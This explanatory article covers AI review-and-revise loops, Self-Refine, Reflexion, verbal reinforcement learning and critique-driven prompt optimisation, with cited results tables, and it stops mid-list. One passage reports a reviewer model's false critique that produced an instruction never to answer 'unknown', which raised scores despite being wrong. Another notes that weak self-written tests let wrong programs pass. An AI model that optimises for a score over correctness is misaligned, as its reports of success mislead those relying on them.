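# Reviewer agents and revision loops: how AI critique improves AI writing, when it fails, and the comparison with verbal reinforcement learning

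## How a review-and-revise loop works

A review-and-revise loop is a way to improve the work of AI systems. One system, here called the *writer*, produces a draft. A second, the *reviewer*, criticises the draft in words, and the writer then revises it using the criticism. One critique followed by one revision is a *round*, and a loop can run for one or several rounds. Developers use these loops for reports, computer code and answers to mathematical questions. The loops have several names, including "evaluator optimizer", the title of a 2024 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

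In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) printed the record of one such loop. The task was to write a one-page brief on the economics of public fast chargers for electric cars in the United States, covering seven topics and quoting sources word for word. One topic was demand charges, the fees that an electric utility bases on a customer's highest power draw. The first draft called these charges the "single largest operational wildcard" for a charging station. The reviewer rejected the passage because it gave neither a price per kilowatt nor a share of operating costs, and pointed out that a source already in use had a figure of $20 per kilowatt. The revised passage included that figure and the resulting charge for a 480-kilowatt station, $9,600 a month.

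A second complaint took longer to settle. The draft cited a news site for the losses of EVgo, a charging company, but the reviewer's instructions required the company's own annual or quarterly report to the US securities regulator. In the first revision, the writer cited a document from the regulator's website. The reviewer opened it, saw that it was a press release EVgo had filed as an attachment, and rejected it too. In the second revision, the writer cited the annual report, and the reviewer approved the brief. The three critiques and two revisions took just under 13 minutes.

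The approved brief still had faults. The instructions called for the company's most recent report, but the brief cited one covering 2024, even though the run took place in May 2026. It quoted only the heading of the report's income statement, not the loss itself. Approval means only that the reviewer found nothing more to object to, so faults may remain.

### The ideas underneath

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that stay fixed when people use the model. A *prompt* is the instruction and material that someone gives the model. The *context* is everything the model receives before it answers, including the prompt, the earlier conversation and any documents. An *agent* is a model that works through a task in steps, often with tools such as web search or a file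 editor.

A critique is added to the writer's context and does not change its weights. The writer in the charging example did better on its second attempt because the reviewer's comments were in its context, and it would start the next brief without them unless someone added them again.

Reinforcement learning is a branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do, and the *reward* is a number that measures how well an action or attempt went. Conventional reinforcement learning uses rewards to change the policy, which for a language model means changing its weights. A revision loop instead changes the model's behaviour through words in its context. Reflexion, a method from 2023, is the best-known attempt to treat this as a kind of reinforcement learning.

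### The procedure and its notation

Here x is the task, yₜ is the draft after t revisions, cₜ is the critique of that draft, and sₜ is the draft's score, if the reviewer gives one. The procedure has four steps.

1. The writer reads x and produces a first draft, y₀.
2. The reviewer reads x and the current draft yₜ, and returns a critique cₜ and perhaps a score sₜ.
3. The loop ends if the stopping rule says so: usually if sₜ has reached a threshold τ, or if t has reached a limit T.
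4. Otherwise the writer reads x, yₜ and cₜ, produces yₜ₊₁, and the loop returns to step 2.

With W for the writer and R for the reviewer, the whole exchange comes down to two lines:

(cₜ, sₜ) = R(x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = W(x, yₜ, cₜ)

The charging brief went from y₀ to y₂, and the loop ended when the reviewer approved y₂.

The critique and the score have different uses. *RAVEL* (2026) describes a writing loop with nearly the same equations. Its reviewer produces a score from 1 to 10 and a written critique. The score determines whether a passage is complete or needs revision, and only the critique goes into the revision step. A writer given only a score of 6 out of 10 would know that something is wrong but not what.

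Some loops don't use a single score. In the service behind the charging example, described in Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the reviewer judges the work against each criterion in a written list called a rubric. The loop ends when the work satisfies the rubric or when it reaches the iteration limit, which is three by default and which users can raise to 20. The loop can also end in failure, for instance when the task description and the rubric contradict each other.

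Who judges the draft matters more than the number in the stopping rule. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) separates loops that end on a judgement of quality from loops that end when a deterministic check passes, such as a suite of software tests. Most writing falls in the first group because no program can certify that an argument is persuasive, though one can check details such as whether a brief contains a dollar figure. The decision to stop is therefore only as good as the reviewer. According to the same paper, a loop without any threshold or limit can over-edit a draft or swing back and forth between versions.

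### What each agent sees

In the equations, the reviewer sees the task and the draft, and the writer sees the critique. Real systems differ from this in ways that affect what the reviewer can catch.

The reviewer of the charging brief had the rubric, the finished file and the same web tools as the writer, but could not see the writer's reasoning. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a set of agents for scholarly writing in which the reviewer cannot see the source documents either, because the software does not give it the function that lists them. This reviewer has to judge the draft as a reader would, since it cannot excuse an unclear claim on the ground that the sources support it. However, it also cannot notice when a source is misquoted.

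Two other systems are more ordinary. *Science or Slop?* (2026), a study of AI-written research papers, pairs an automated conference-style reviewer with an editing agent. In *CoWriter* (2026), a person and several AI agents write together, and reviews appear in the chat, where both the person and the leading agent can act on them.

| Loop | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer returns |
|---|---|---|
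| Nowicki and Bhat | Rubric, finished brief, live web pages | Topics covered, citations verified, a line for each failure |
| *Artificial Organisations* | Task and draft, no sources | Score from 0 to 100 (typical pass mark 85), at most 1,000 words of comment |
| *Science or Slop?* | Current manuscript, up to 50,000 characters | Summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, rating from 1 to 10 |
| *CoWriter* | Writing goal and current document | Summary, strengths, issues, the most important fix, sometimes a gap in coverage |

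A long paper exceeds the 50,000-character limit, so the reviewer receives a shortened text and may complain that something is missing when the full paper contains it.

Builders also have to decide whether the reviewer remembers earlier rounds. In *Science or Slop?* each review starts from the current manuscript, and the service that Nowicki and Bhat describe creates a new reviewer for every pass. A reviewer without memory rereads the whole draft, so it may catch damage from the last revision. But it has no record of what it asked for before, so it could ask for the opposite.

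### Four sources of critique

The simplest reviewer is the model that wrote the draft, which is asked to criticise it in the same conversation. This needs no second system, but the reviewer's context still holds everything that led to the draft, including any misreading of the task. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) uses probability to compare this with review in a new session. A reviewer in the same session draws its findings from P(findings | artifact, G), where the artifact is the work under review and G is the record of how the model produced it, while a reviewer in a new session draws them from P(findings | artifact).

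That new session provides a second source of critique, another copy of the same model with a different context. The copy has not seen the writer's reasoning and has no earlier statement to defend. But it shares the habits and knowledge gaps that training left in the model, so a false belief that caused an error in the draft may also keep the copy from noticing the error.

A different model also has different weights, and might notice what the writer's own model would miss. Song cautions that a model from another developer may have learned from much the same data, and that whether the two make the same mistakes needs to be measured. Changing the model usually changes the reviewer's ability too, so if a stronger model finds more faults, the reason may be its ability rather than its independence.

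The last source is a reviewer with tools or documents, which can run the code, open the cited page or look up the figure. This can be combined with any of the other three. In the charging example, the reviewer was the same model as the writer, in a fresh context and with web access. It fetched all six cited pages and confirmed that each quotation appeared there word for word, which nobody could establish from the draft alone. It didn't need web access to reject the press release, because the brief's source list labelled the document as an exhibit to a different kind of filing and the rubric ruled out press releases.

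Research papers usually divide feedback into two categories. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) calls feedback intrinsic when the model generates it from its current knowledge alone, and extrinsic when it draws on outside knowledge, tools or measurements. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) lists the outside sources researchers have tried, including human comments, numerical reward functions, compilers, search engines and specialised databases, and notes that the cost of human feedback drove the search for substitutes. The boundary between the categories is not quite settled. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) counts other models as external signals, although a different model that reads only the task and the draft adds a second judgement but no new evidence. It is clearer to reserve *external feedback* for information that the writer did not produce, such as a test result, a source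 document, an answer key or a person's comment, and to treat another model's opinion separately.

### Self-Refine, the historical starting point

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the field its basic method, using the simplest source of criticism, the model itself. One language model wrote a draft, criticised it and revised it, with no further training and no outside information. Most earlier methods trained a specialised model to do the revising, which required examples of good revisions for every kind of task.

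The algorithm uses three prompts, each with a few worked examples. The first produces y₀ from x. The second gives the model x and yₜ and asks for a critique. The third asks for a new draft, and here the method differs from the two-line version above, because the model sees the whole history:

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, c₀, y₁, c₁, …, yₜ, cₜ)

M is the same model throughout. The loop stopped after four iterations, or earlier if the critique indicated that no more work was needed. For tasks with competing qualities, the model also scored each quality, and the scores helped to choose among the versions. For example, a revised acronym can be easier to pronounce but less closely related to the title it stands for.

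In one published example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis. The first reply is a stock remark about the game as a way to socialise and stay active. The critique is that the reply contains nothing about table tennis and shows no understanding of what the user might want. The revised reply mentions reflexes and coordination and asks whether the user has played before.

In their slides, Madaan and colleagues suggest that the effect is contrastive, because the earlier drafts stay in the context and show the model what not to generate. They also compare it to a surface-level form of gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce error, although no weights change during revision.

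The experiments covered seven tasks and three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each cell below shows the first draft's result, then the refined draft's, in percent.

| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | Preference | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
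| Inventing an acronym for a title | Preference | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Making code more readable | Well-named variables | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Making code run faster | Programs improved | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Writing a text around 20 to 30 given words | Coverage | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| School mathematics | Correct answers | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

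Madaan and colleagues put the average gain at about 20 percentage points, but that average combines two kinds of measurement. The mathematics figures are ordinary success rates, while the preference figures are the share of comparisons each draft won against the other. The two dialogue scores for each model therefore add up to 100. GPT-4's rise from 25.4 to 74.6 means that the refined reply won about three comparisons in four, but these scores don't measure how much better it was.

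GPT-4 also judged these contests, so in the last column a single model wrote, reviewed and judged the outputs. People who compared dialogue replies without knowing which had been refined chose the refined one 48% of the time and the first one 20%, and had no preference in the rest. This supports the direction of the result, though by a narrower margin than GPT-4's 74.6% might suggest.

Most of the gain on code came in the first round. Averaged over the three models, the share of programs that ran faster rose from 22.0% to 27.0% after one round, 27.9% after two and 28.8% after three. Over the same rounds, coverage of the given words rose from 29.0% to 40.3%, 46.7% and 49.7%. The sentiment reversal score rose more evenly, from 33.9 to 34.9, 36.1 and 36.8.

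A further experiment tested whether the content of the critique mattered or whether a second attempt was enough. The model revised its work after a specific critique (for instance, to avoid repeating a calculation inside a loop), after a generic one (to make the code more efficient), or with no critique.

| Task | Specific critique | Generic critique | No critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code run faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
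| Reversing sentiment | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing an acronym | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

The order is the same in every row, but specific feedback made a large difference only in sentiment reversal. With 1,000 programs in the code test, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. For acronyms, a vague request to improve did nearly as well as a detailed one.

The gains may come simply from producing several drafts, since one of them is likely to be good. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to use the extra computing: sequential scaling, where each attempt builds on the last, and parallel scaling, where the model makes separate attempts and some procedure combines them or picks one. Madaan and colleagues tested whether extra drafts explain the gains by having ChatGPT write four drafts with no critique and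 comparing the refined output with all four. Judges still preferred the refined output, so the extra drafts alone do not account for the result, at least on the tasks tested.

### Why mathematics hardly moved

GPT-4's rise from 92.9% to 93.1% on a test of 1,319 questions amounts to about three more correct answers. GPT-4 had little room to improve, but that cannot be the main reason for the lack of progress, because GPT-3.5 got more than a third of its answers wrong and did not improve at all.

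The problem was that the critiques missed most of the errors. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, though about 25% of its first answers were wrong. Even if all the other critiques had been of wrong answers, roughly three quarters of the errors would have passed without objection. A wrong arithmetic solution often reads as smoothly as a right one, and the model had no other way to check its work. The gain rose to about five points when an outside source told the loop whether the current answer was wrong, but that is a different procedure because the source knew the correct answer.

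In a hand inspection of 70 cases from mathematics and code optimisation, half of them failures, the critique was again the main source of failure. In 33% of the failures it put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. In the other 6%, the critique was good but the model carried it out badly. The sample is small, but the difference is large. These models were much better at following instructions about their work than at working out what the instructions should be.

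The loop fails when the model falls below some level of ability. Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time, could not reliably produce critiques in the required form. Even when given a ready-made critique, it often repeated its old answer or wrote an invented conversation.

All of these models are long superseded. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 4 January 2024 for text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 version in the experiments, and 23 October 2026 for the model names gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4. OpenAI also plans to shut down GPT-5, a much later model, on 11 December 2026. Later studies of self-refinement have also found its gains limited or unstable. The percentages in the tables are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would gain, and finding that number requires measuring it on the model and task at hand.

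## Verbal reinforcement learning and how far the comparison holds

Self-Refine hardly improved answers to mathematics problems because the model could not tell which ones were wrong. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent that information. The agent attempts a task, gets a signal of success or failure, writes a short account of what went wrong, and reads the account before trying again. The paper calls this verbal reinforcement learning.

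Conventional reinforcement learning often keeps improving an agent over thousands of attempts, and the agent retains what it has learned. Someone who builds a revision loop and takes the name "verbal reinforcement learning" literally will expect the same from a writer and a reviewer.

### How Reflexion works

Reflexion has three models and a text memory. The *actor* attempts the task, by issuing commands in a game, searching for information or writing a program. A *trajectory* is the record of every action and response in an attempt. The *evaluator* scores the trajectory, often only as pass or fail. The *self-reflection model* reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes what the actor should do differently. The *memory* holds these reflections, usually one to three so that they fit in the actor's context.

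The actor corresponds to the writer in a revision loop. The reviewer does the work of both the evaluator, which decides whether the attempt is good enough, and the self-reflection model, which writes the critique.

1. The actor attempts the task with an empty memory, which gives the trajectory τ₀.
2. The evaluator scores the trajectory: rₜ = E(τₜ).
3. The loop ends if the attempt passes or if the number of attempts reaches a limit.
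4. Otherwise the self-reflection model writes a reflection, and the system adds it to the memory, dropping the oldest one if the memory is full.
5. The actor tries again with the reflections in its context.

In games, the fifth step starts over because the system resets the environment. In programming, the actor also receives its previous code and the test results, so the new attempt is closer to a revision.

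Shinn and colleagues write the policy as π_θ(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. In conventional reinforcement learning, θ stands for the model's weights, but in Reflexion it is a pair, θ = {M, mem}, where M is the actor's model and mem is the memory. M never changes, so all the learning happens in mem. The definition is legitimate because new text in the context changes how likely the actor is to take each action. But it also means that everything the agent has learned fits into three short passages of text.

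### A failed attempt and the next one

One published example comes from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent's task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. At desk 1, the game listed both a mug and a desk lamp among other objects, but the agent took the mug and left to look for a lamp elsewhere. At desk 2, which had no lamp, it wrote that it had found one and tried twice to use it. The game returned "Nothing happens" both times, and the attempt failed.

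The agent wrote in its reflection that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

Only one of those lessons seems to have helped. The agent again took the mug first, so the order of the search was probably not the problem. It succeeded because it knew where the lamp was and stayed there. This knowledge was useful because the reset had left the room unchanged, but it would not help in a room with the lamp somewhere else.

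### Results and failures

In the ALFWorld experiment, the agent with Reflexion solved 130 of 134 tasks (97%) over 12 consecutive trials, 22 percentage points more than a strong baseline. The agent without reflections could also reset and try again, but it stopped improving after six or seven trials. These figures are cumulative, with a task counted as solved once any attempt succeeds, so the 97% is not a first-try success rate.

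HotPotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On 100 of these questions, Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39% to 51% when the agent had to search for the facts, and from 68% to 80% when it received the right passages. Agents that retried without reflection did not correctly answer any of the questions they had missed on the first attempt. In another comparison, an agent that saw its last trajectory and a reflection on it scored 8 points higher than one that saw only the trajectory.

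The best-known programming result is on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Reflexion solved 91% of them, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. Results on other benchmarks were mixed.

| Programming test | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
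| 40 hard LeetCode problems, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% |

MBPP is another collection of short exercises, and the loss there came from the evaluator. In these experiments the model wrote up to six tests, and the loop ended when the program passed them. Of the programs that passed, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval in Python and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP. Weak tests end the loop too early, and a mistaken test can lead the agent to try to repair a correct program.

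The Rust problems also served for an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time.

| Version | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 30 |
| Reflections, but no tests | 26 |
| Tests, but no reflections | 30 |
| Both | 34 |

Each difference is only four problems, so the exact sizes mean little, but the order makes sense. Without tests, the agent could not tell when its program was correct and kept making harmful edits. With tests but no written explanation, it found errors but failed to fix them.

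Two other experiments showed no benefit. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion. On WebShop, where an agent must find and buy products in an online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They concluded that Reflexion cannot solve tasks that require a lot of varied exploration. In ALFWorld the agent can see its available actions, but in WebShop it has to come up with a better search query.

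### Which experiments had a true success signal

The gains are easier to interpret once it is clear what the evaluator knew.

| Experiment | What told the agent how it had done | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | The game reported completed tasks; a simple rule or a language model spotted failing attempts | True result for success, estimate for failure |
| HotPotQA | Exact match with the correct answer | True result |
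| Programming | Tests that the model wrote and the computer ran | Real execution, but possibly wrong tests |

The simple rule in ALFWorld triggered a reflection when the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or when it took more than 30 actions.

The HotPotQA experiment should worry someone planning a writing loop. Shinn and colleagues write that the agent corrected its mistakes without access to the correct answer. The agent never saw the answer, but it received a grade based on it. It retried only the questions graded wrong, so it never spoiled a correct answer and its score could not fall.

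*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) measured the effect of this help. GPT-3.5 corrected its own answers on three reasoning benchmarks, first using the correct labels to decide when to stop and then without them. On one benchmark, accuracy was 75.8% before self-correction, 89.7% with the labels, and 38.1% after a single round without them. On the other two, accuracy rose by 8.4 and 3 points with the labels and fell by about a point on each without them.

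One explanation, from *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), is that a request to look again contains no information that conflicts with the first answer, so on objective tasks the model does something close to generating a fresh answer, which may be better or worse. A report has no answer key, so the HotPotQA results are weak evidence of what a reviewer can achieve by reading a draft.

### The comparison item by item

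| Conventional reinforcement learning | Reflexion | Revision loop for writing |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** the model's weights determine what it does | Fixed weights plus a memory | Fixed weights plus the draft and critique |
| **Action:** a move in the environment | A command, a search or a program | A draft or a revision |
| **Reward:** a number for the outcome | Usually pass or fail | The reviewer's score, if there is one |
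| **Update:** a change to the weights | A new reflection in the memory | A new critique in the context |
| **Credit assignment:** finding which actions caused the outcome | The self-reflection model names the mistake | The reviewer names the faulty passage |
| **Memory:** lessons stay in the weights | The last one to three reflections | Whatever the system keeps in the context |
| **Critic:** a learned estimate of future reward | No direct counterpart | The reviewer's written opinion |

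The last row causes the most confusion, because many papers call the reviewer a critic. In *actor-critic* methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, the critic estimates a quantity called the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

This is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. E stands for the average over possible futures, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The critic learns by comparing its estimates with the rewards that arrive and with its own later estimates. If its estimate for an action is too high, training lowers it.

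A reviewer that is only prompted makes no forecast that anyone checks. It may call the introduction weak in every draft it reads, and nothing in the loop will correct it. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer counterpart to the critic in reinforcement learning. Its critic learns from recorded steps to predict in words what will happen after an action, then bases its written critique on several such predictions. Training compares the predictions with what happened. Unlike Reflexion, the method also changes the model's weights.

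### What words add to a score

Verbal reinforcement learning has an advantage in credit assignment. If an agent fails after 30 moves, a reward of zero doesn't show which move to change, but a critique can identify the move and suggest another.

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) work out how large this advantage can be. In their example, an agent searches for a hidden solution with L steps and k options for each step. They compare four kinds of feedback by how many attempts can keep revealing something new about the reward. The last column applies their formulas to five steps with ten options each, leaving out constant factors.

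| Feedback after each attempt | Growth in difficulty | k = 10, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are correct | kᴸ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | k × L | 50 |
| The correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | Constant | 1 |

The first row shows an ordinary reward. Feedback that only locates the error cuts the difficulty from 100,000 to 50, because the agent can work out one step at a time.

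The proof assumes that the agent can interpret the feedback and that the feedback is unbiased, meaning roughly that the true account of the task fits the feedback at least as well as any false account does. An agent learns nothing from random text, however long it continues. In the example, the feedback always correctly identifies the first error, whereas in Self-Refine's failed cases the critique often gave the wrong location for the error.

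Written feedback does not always work better than numerical feedback. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) describes a system that improves prompts for removing personal details from text. On one dataset, the system scored about 0.69 with plain numerical feedback and about 0.56 with rich written feedback. It scored 0.74 with numerical feedback followed by written feedback. The versions also differed in which stage of the search they used, so the type of feedback may not fully explain the difference in scores.

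*Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested eight models on an open-ended task. Reflection raised every model's pass rate, but in 85% of 567 attempts after reflection, the model repeated the same category of failure. A plain instruction to retry did about as well as two of the three reflective prompts, whereas on HotPotQA retrying alone brought no improvement. Tests of critiques therefore need a baseline in which the model retries without a critique.

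### Revising a draft and learning a lesson

The comparison is weakest on how long the learning lasts. Reflexion starts each task with an empty memory, and within a task it keeps at most three reflections, so a fourth replaces the first.

Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that their verbal reinforcement learning method does not guarantee improvement and can get stuck on a mediocre solution. Conventional reinforcement learning has mathematical guarantees, but they rest on assumptions that large language models rarely meet, so this difference is smaller than it may seem. The bigger difference is the source of the feedback. In a game, the feedback can be a fact about the environment, such as whether a task was completed, while a reviewer that calls an argument unconvincing is giving an opinion. A writer that follows that opinion may improve the draft only by the reviewer's standards.

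People use the term "verbal reinforcement learning" for two different activities. In the first, a system uses a critique to revise one piece of work and doesn't need the critique afterward. This resembles editing more than learning. In the second, a system turns experience into advice for tasks it has not yet seen. For a writing system, "add the price per kilowatt to the second paragraph" is an example of the first, and "give a figure for every cost you mention" could be an example of the second.

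Testing the second kind requires new tasks. In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on ACE, a method that stores lessons as separate rules in a written playbook. After 30 rounds of attempts and updates, they tested the playbook on tasks that had not been used to write it. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the agent, accuracy on web research rose from 28.9% to 37.3%, so some lessons carried over to the new tasks.

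The playbook didn't always help. It lowered GPT-5.4 Nano's accuracy at ranking responses by quality from 67.2% to 62.7%. Vassilyev and colleagues suggest that step-by-step rules drawn from failures interfered with a task that needs judgement. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when the reviewing model could compare a successful and a failed attempt at the same task before proposing a rule. This suggests that comparing good and bad drafts on the same subject may improve a writing loop more than collecting complaints.

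### The wider use of the term

Since 2023 the term has spread well beyond Reflexion. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), applies it to any method in which natural-language feedback shapes an agent's outputs, its policy or the definition of its task. The survey sorts these methods by when the language takes effect.

| Role of language | What it changes | How long the effect lasts |
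|---|---|---|
| Grounding signal | The goal, the situation, the available actions or the reward | It defines the task |
| Deliberative feedback | The output or the reasoning | One attempt, or longer with a memory |
| Learning signal | Training data and weights | All later uses of the model |

Their example is an agent that repairs software. A written description of the bug defines its goal, which is grounding. The agent then writes a fix, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises, which is deliberative feedback. If developers later train the model on its successful and failed attempts, the same material becomes a learning signal. Self-Refine and Reflexion both use deliberative feedback.

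The scheme is useful because it distinguishes methods by how long their effects last, but it is very broad as a definition. Its third category includes training on human preferences, which reduces a person's judgement that one answer is better than another to a single number, so very little of the feedback is verbal when it reaches the model. Saying that a system uses verbal reinforcement learning therefore doesn't establish whether anything will be different the next time it runs. Tayal and colleagues also list the lack of formal guarantees as an open problem. One approach they propose is to treat a written critic as an unreliable source with a known limit on its error rate and work out how much an agent can learn from it.

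### Rewriting the prompt

Some systems collect critiques of several outputs and use them to revise the writer's prompt, which then applies to every later task.

*TextGrad* (2024) describes this in the language of neural network training. There, a *gradient* is a list of numbers that shows how a small change to each weight would affect the error. An algorithm called backpropagation computes it by working backwards from the error through each part of the network. TextGrad works backwards in the same order, but a language model supplies comments in place of the numbers. For a single prompt there are four steps:

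1. The model answers a question using the current prompt, and an evaluation compares the answer with the correct one.
2. A language model explains how the answer should change to get a better evaluation.
3. It then explains how the prompt should change to produce such an answer.
4. Finally, it rewrites the prompt.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds a search over many prompts. It runs a prompt on a few tasks and collects the trajectories, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler error messages. A language model reads these, identifies the instructions at fault and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same few tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a larger set of tasks.

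GEPA keeps a pool of prompts that are each the best on at least one task, drops any that another prompt beats overall, and picks the next prompt to improve from that pool. This keeps the search from getting stuck on one promising prompt that can't get any better. On four tasks, the average gain was 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always improving the current best prompt.

In one case, the starting prompt for a search system was a single line asking for a query. The final prompt was more than a page long and included instructions to look for documents that the first search had missed and to avoid paraphrasing the original question. Such general lessons can help with new questions.

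Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes a model's weights based on how the scores of its attempts compare. Each scored attempt is called a rollout.

| Qwen3 8B, a small open model | Average over six tasks | AIME 2025, competition mathematics | Rollouts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 45.2 | 27.3 | – |
| GRPO | 48.9 | 38.0 | 24,000 |
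| GEPA | 54.9 | 32.0 | 1,839 to 7,051 |

GEPA won on five of the six tasks and lost on AIME. The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from one task, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while TextGrad raised it to 59.1.

Later results are more mixed. Vassilyev and colleagues ran GEPA on a light budget, and it lowered GPT-5.4 Nano's score on AppWorld, a set of multi-step coding tasks, from 81.5% to 76.2%. On a harder set of those tasks, the score fell from 75.8% to 66.7%. But the same agent gained 8 points on web research.

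Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, used actual reinforcement learning to train a small model to write prompts, using each prompt's accuracy as the reward. The trained model's prompts beat those from GEPA and TextGrad on two of three benchmarks and lost to both on the third. They also had models revise their own prompts after seeing how those prompts performed. The gain was 3 points or less in nearly every case. The exception was a 9-point gain for an untrained model whose first prompts had been poor.

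### Whether textual gradients behave like gradients

Vassilyev and colleagues call the analogy "functional, not formal". A written comment acts like a gradient because it turns experience into a proposed change. But there is no loss function to minimize, and a comment can be vague, contradictory or wrong.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the analogy's predictions in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert science questions, unusual arithmetic, and puzzles about who is lying.

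| If comments worked like gradients | What happened |
|---|---|
| Working backwards in steps should matter | A single request to rewrite the prompt did about as well, except on the lying puzzles in one setting |
| Wrong answers in the training data should do harm | No significant harm in the main comparisons |
| Long training on 30 examples should lead to memorising them | No sign of it after 100 steps |
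| Training on wrong answers should teach the wrong answers | The model did not learn them |

Some of these tests had only five runs per version, so they could have missed moderate effects. According to Melcer and colleagues, the most likely explanation is that the rewritten prompts mostly contain general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short. The model can produce such advice even when the answer key is wrong.

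One of their best prompts came from a false critique. In the lying puzzles, "unknown" is occasionally the correct answer, but the model gave it far too often. A reviewing model wrongly claimed that one puzzle had a definite solution, and the next prompt included an instruction never to accept "unknown". Although that instruction was false, accuracy went up because definite answers are correct much more often. A higher score is therefore poor evidence that a critique was correct.

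In *STEVE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found behaviour that looks more like ordinary training gone wrong. Starting from a prompt with 74.1% accuracy, an update based on a failed answer raised accuracy to 88.9%, while one based on a correct answer lowered it to 38.5%. When they kept revising the prompt using only failures, it grew to more than 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and after 12 steps its accuracy had fallen to 73.2%. The prompt had accumulated special rules for hard cases, which led the model to make mistakes on easy ones.

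This need not contradict the earlier tests, which found no memorising but did not restrict the training examples to failures. It shows how a prompt can get worse when every complaint adds a rule. *STEVE* addresses this by testing each new prompt on the failed cases and on 20 examples from a pool that the original prompt handled correctly. The system accepts the new prompt only if the gain on the failed cases outweighs the loss on the other examples, with the loss counting at least one and a half times as much.

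## Deciding whether a task will gain from a reviewer

A revision can repair a faulty draft or spoil a good one, so a reviewer is worth adding only if the repairs outweigh the damage. *STEVE* weighs changes to a prompt in much the same way. A reviewer is most likely to help when faults are easier to spot than to avoid, when the reviewer knows or can check something the writer did not, and when the first draft leaves room to improve.

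The charging brief met all these conditions, but many tasks meet only one or two. For the brief, a missing price was easy to notice, the reviewer opened the cited pages, and the first draft broke its instructions in several places.

### Where checking is easier than writing

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and concluded that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it only for some tasks, although early researchers on self-correction often assumed it was easier without that limit. The survey found no reliable evidence that, for tasks in general, a prompted model could improve its own best answers without outside information.

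One of their exceptions is a request to name some politicians who were born in New York. A model can check each name in its list with a separate, simpler question. Another is the Game of 24, where the player combines four given numbers to make 24. Finding the combination can be hard, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic.

A reviewer can check some parts of a report separately, by comparing each claim with its source and confirming that every required topic appears. But it can't use separate checks like these to decide whether the argument is persuasive or whether the report leaves out something important.

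### The arithmetic of one round

A simple model shows how the conditions interact. It is only an illustration, and it treats every draft as either right or wrong.

- p is the chance that the first draft is right.
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches the fault in a wrong draft.
- r is the chance that the writer then repairs it.
- f is the chance that the reviewer raises a false alarm about a right draft.
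- b is the chance that the false alarm leads the writer to spoil it.

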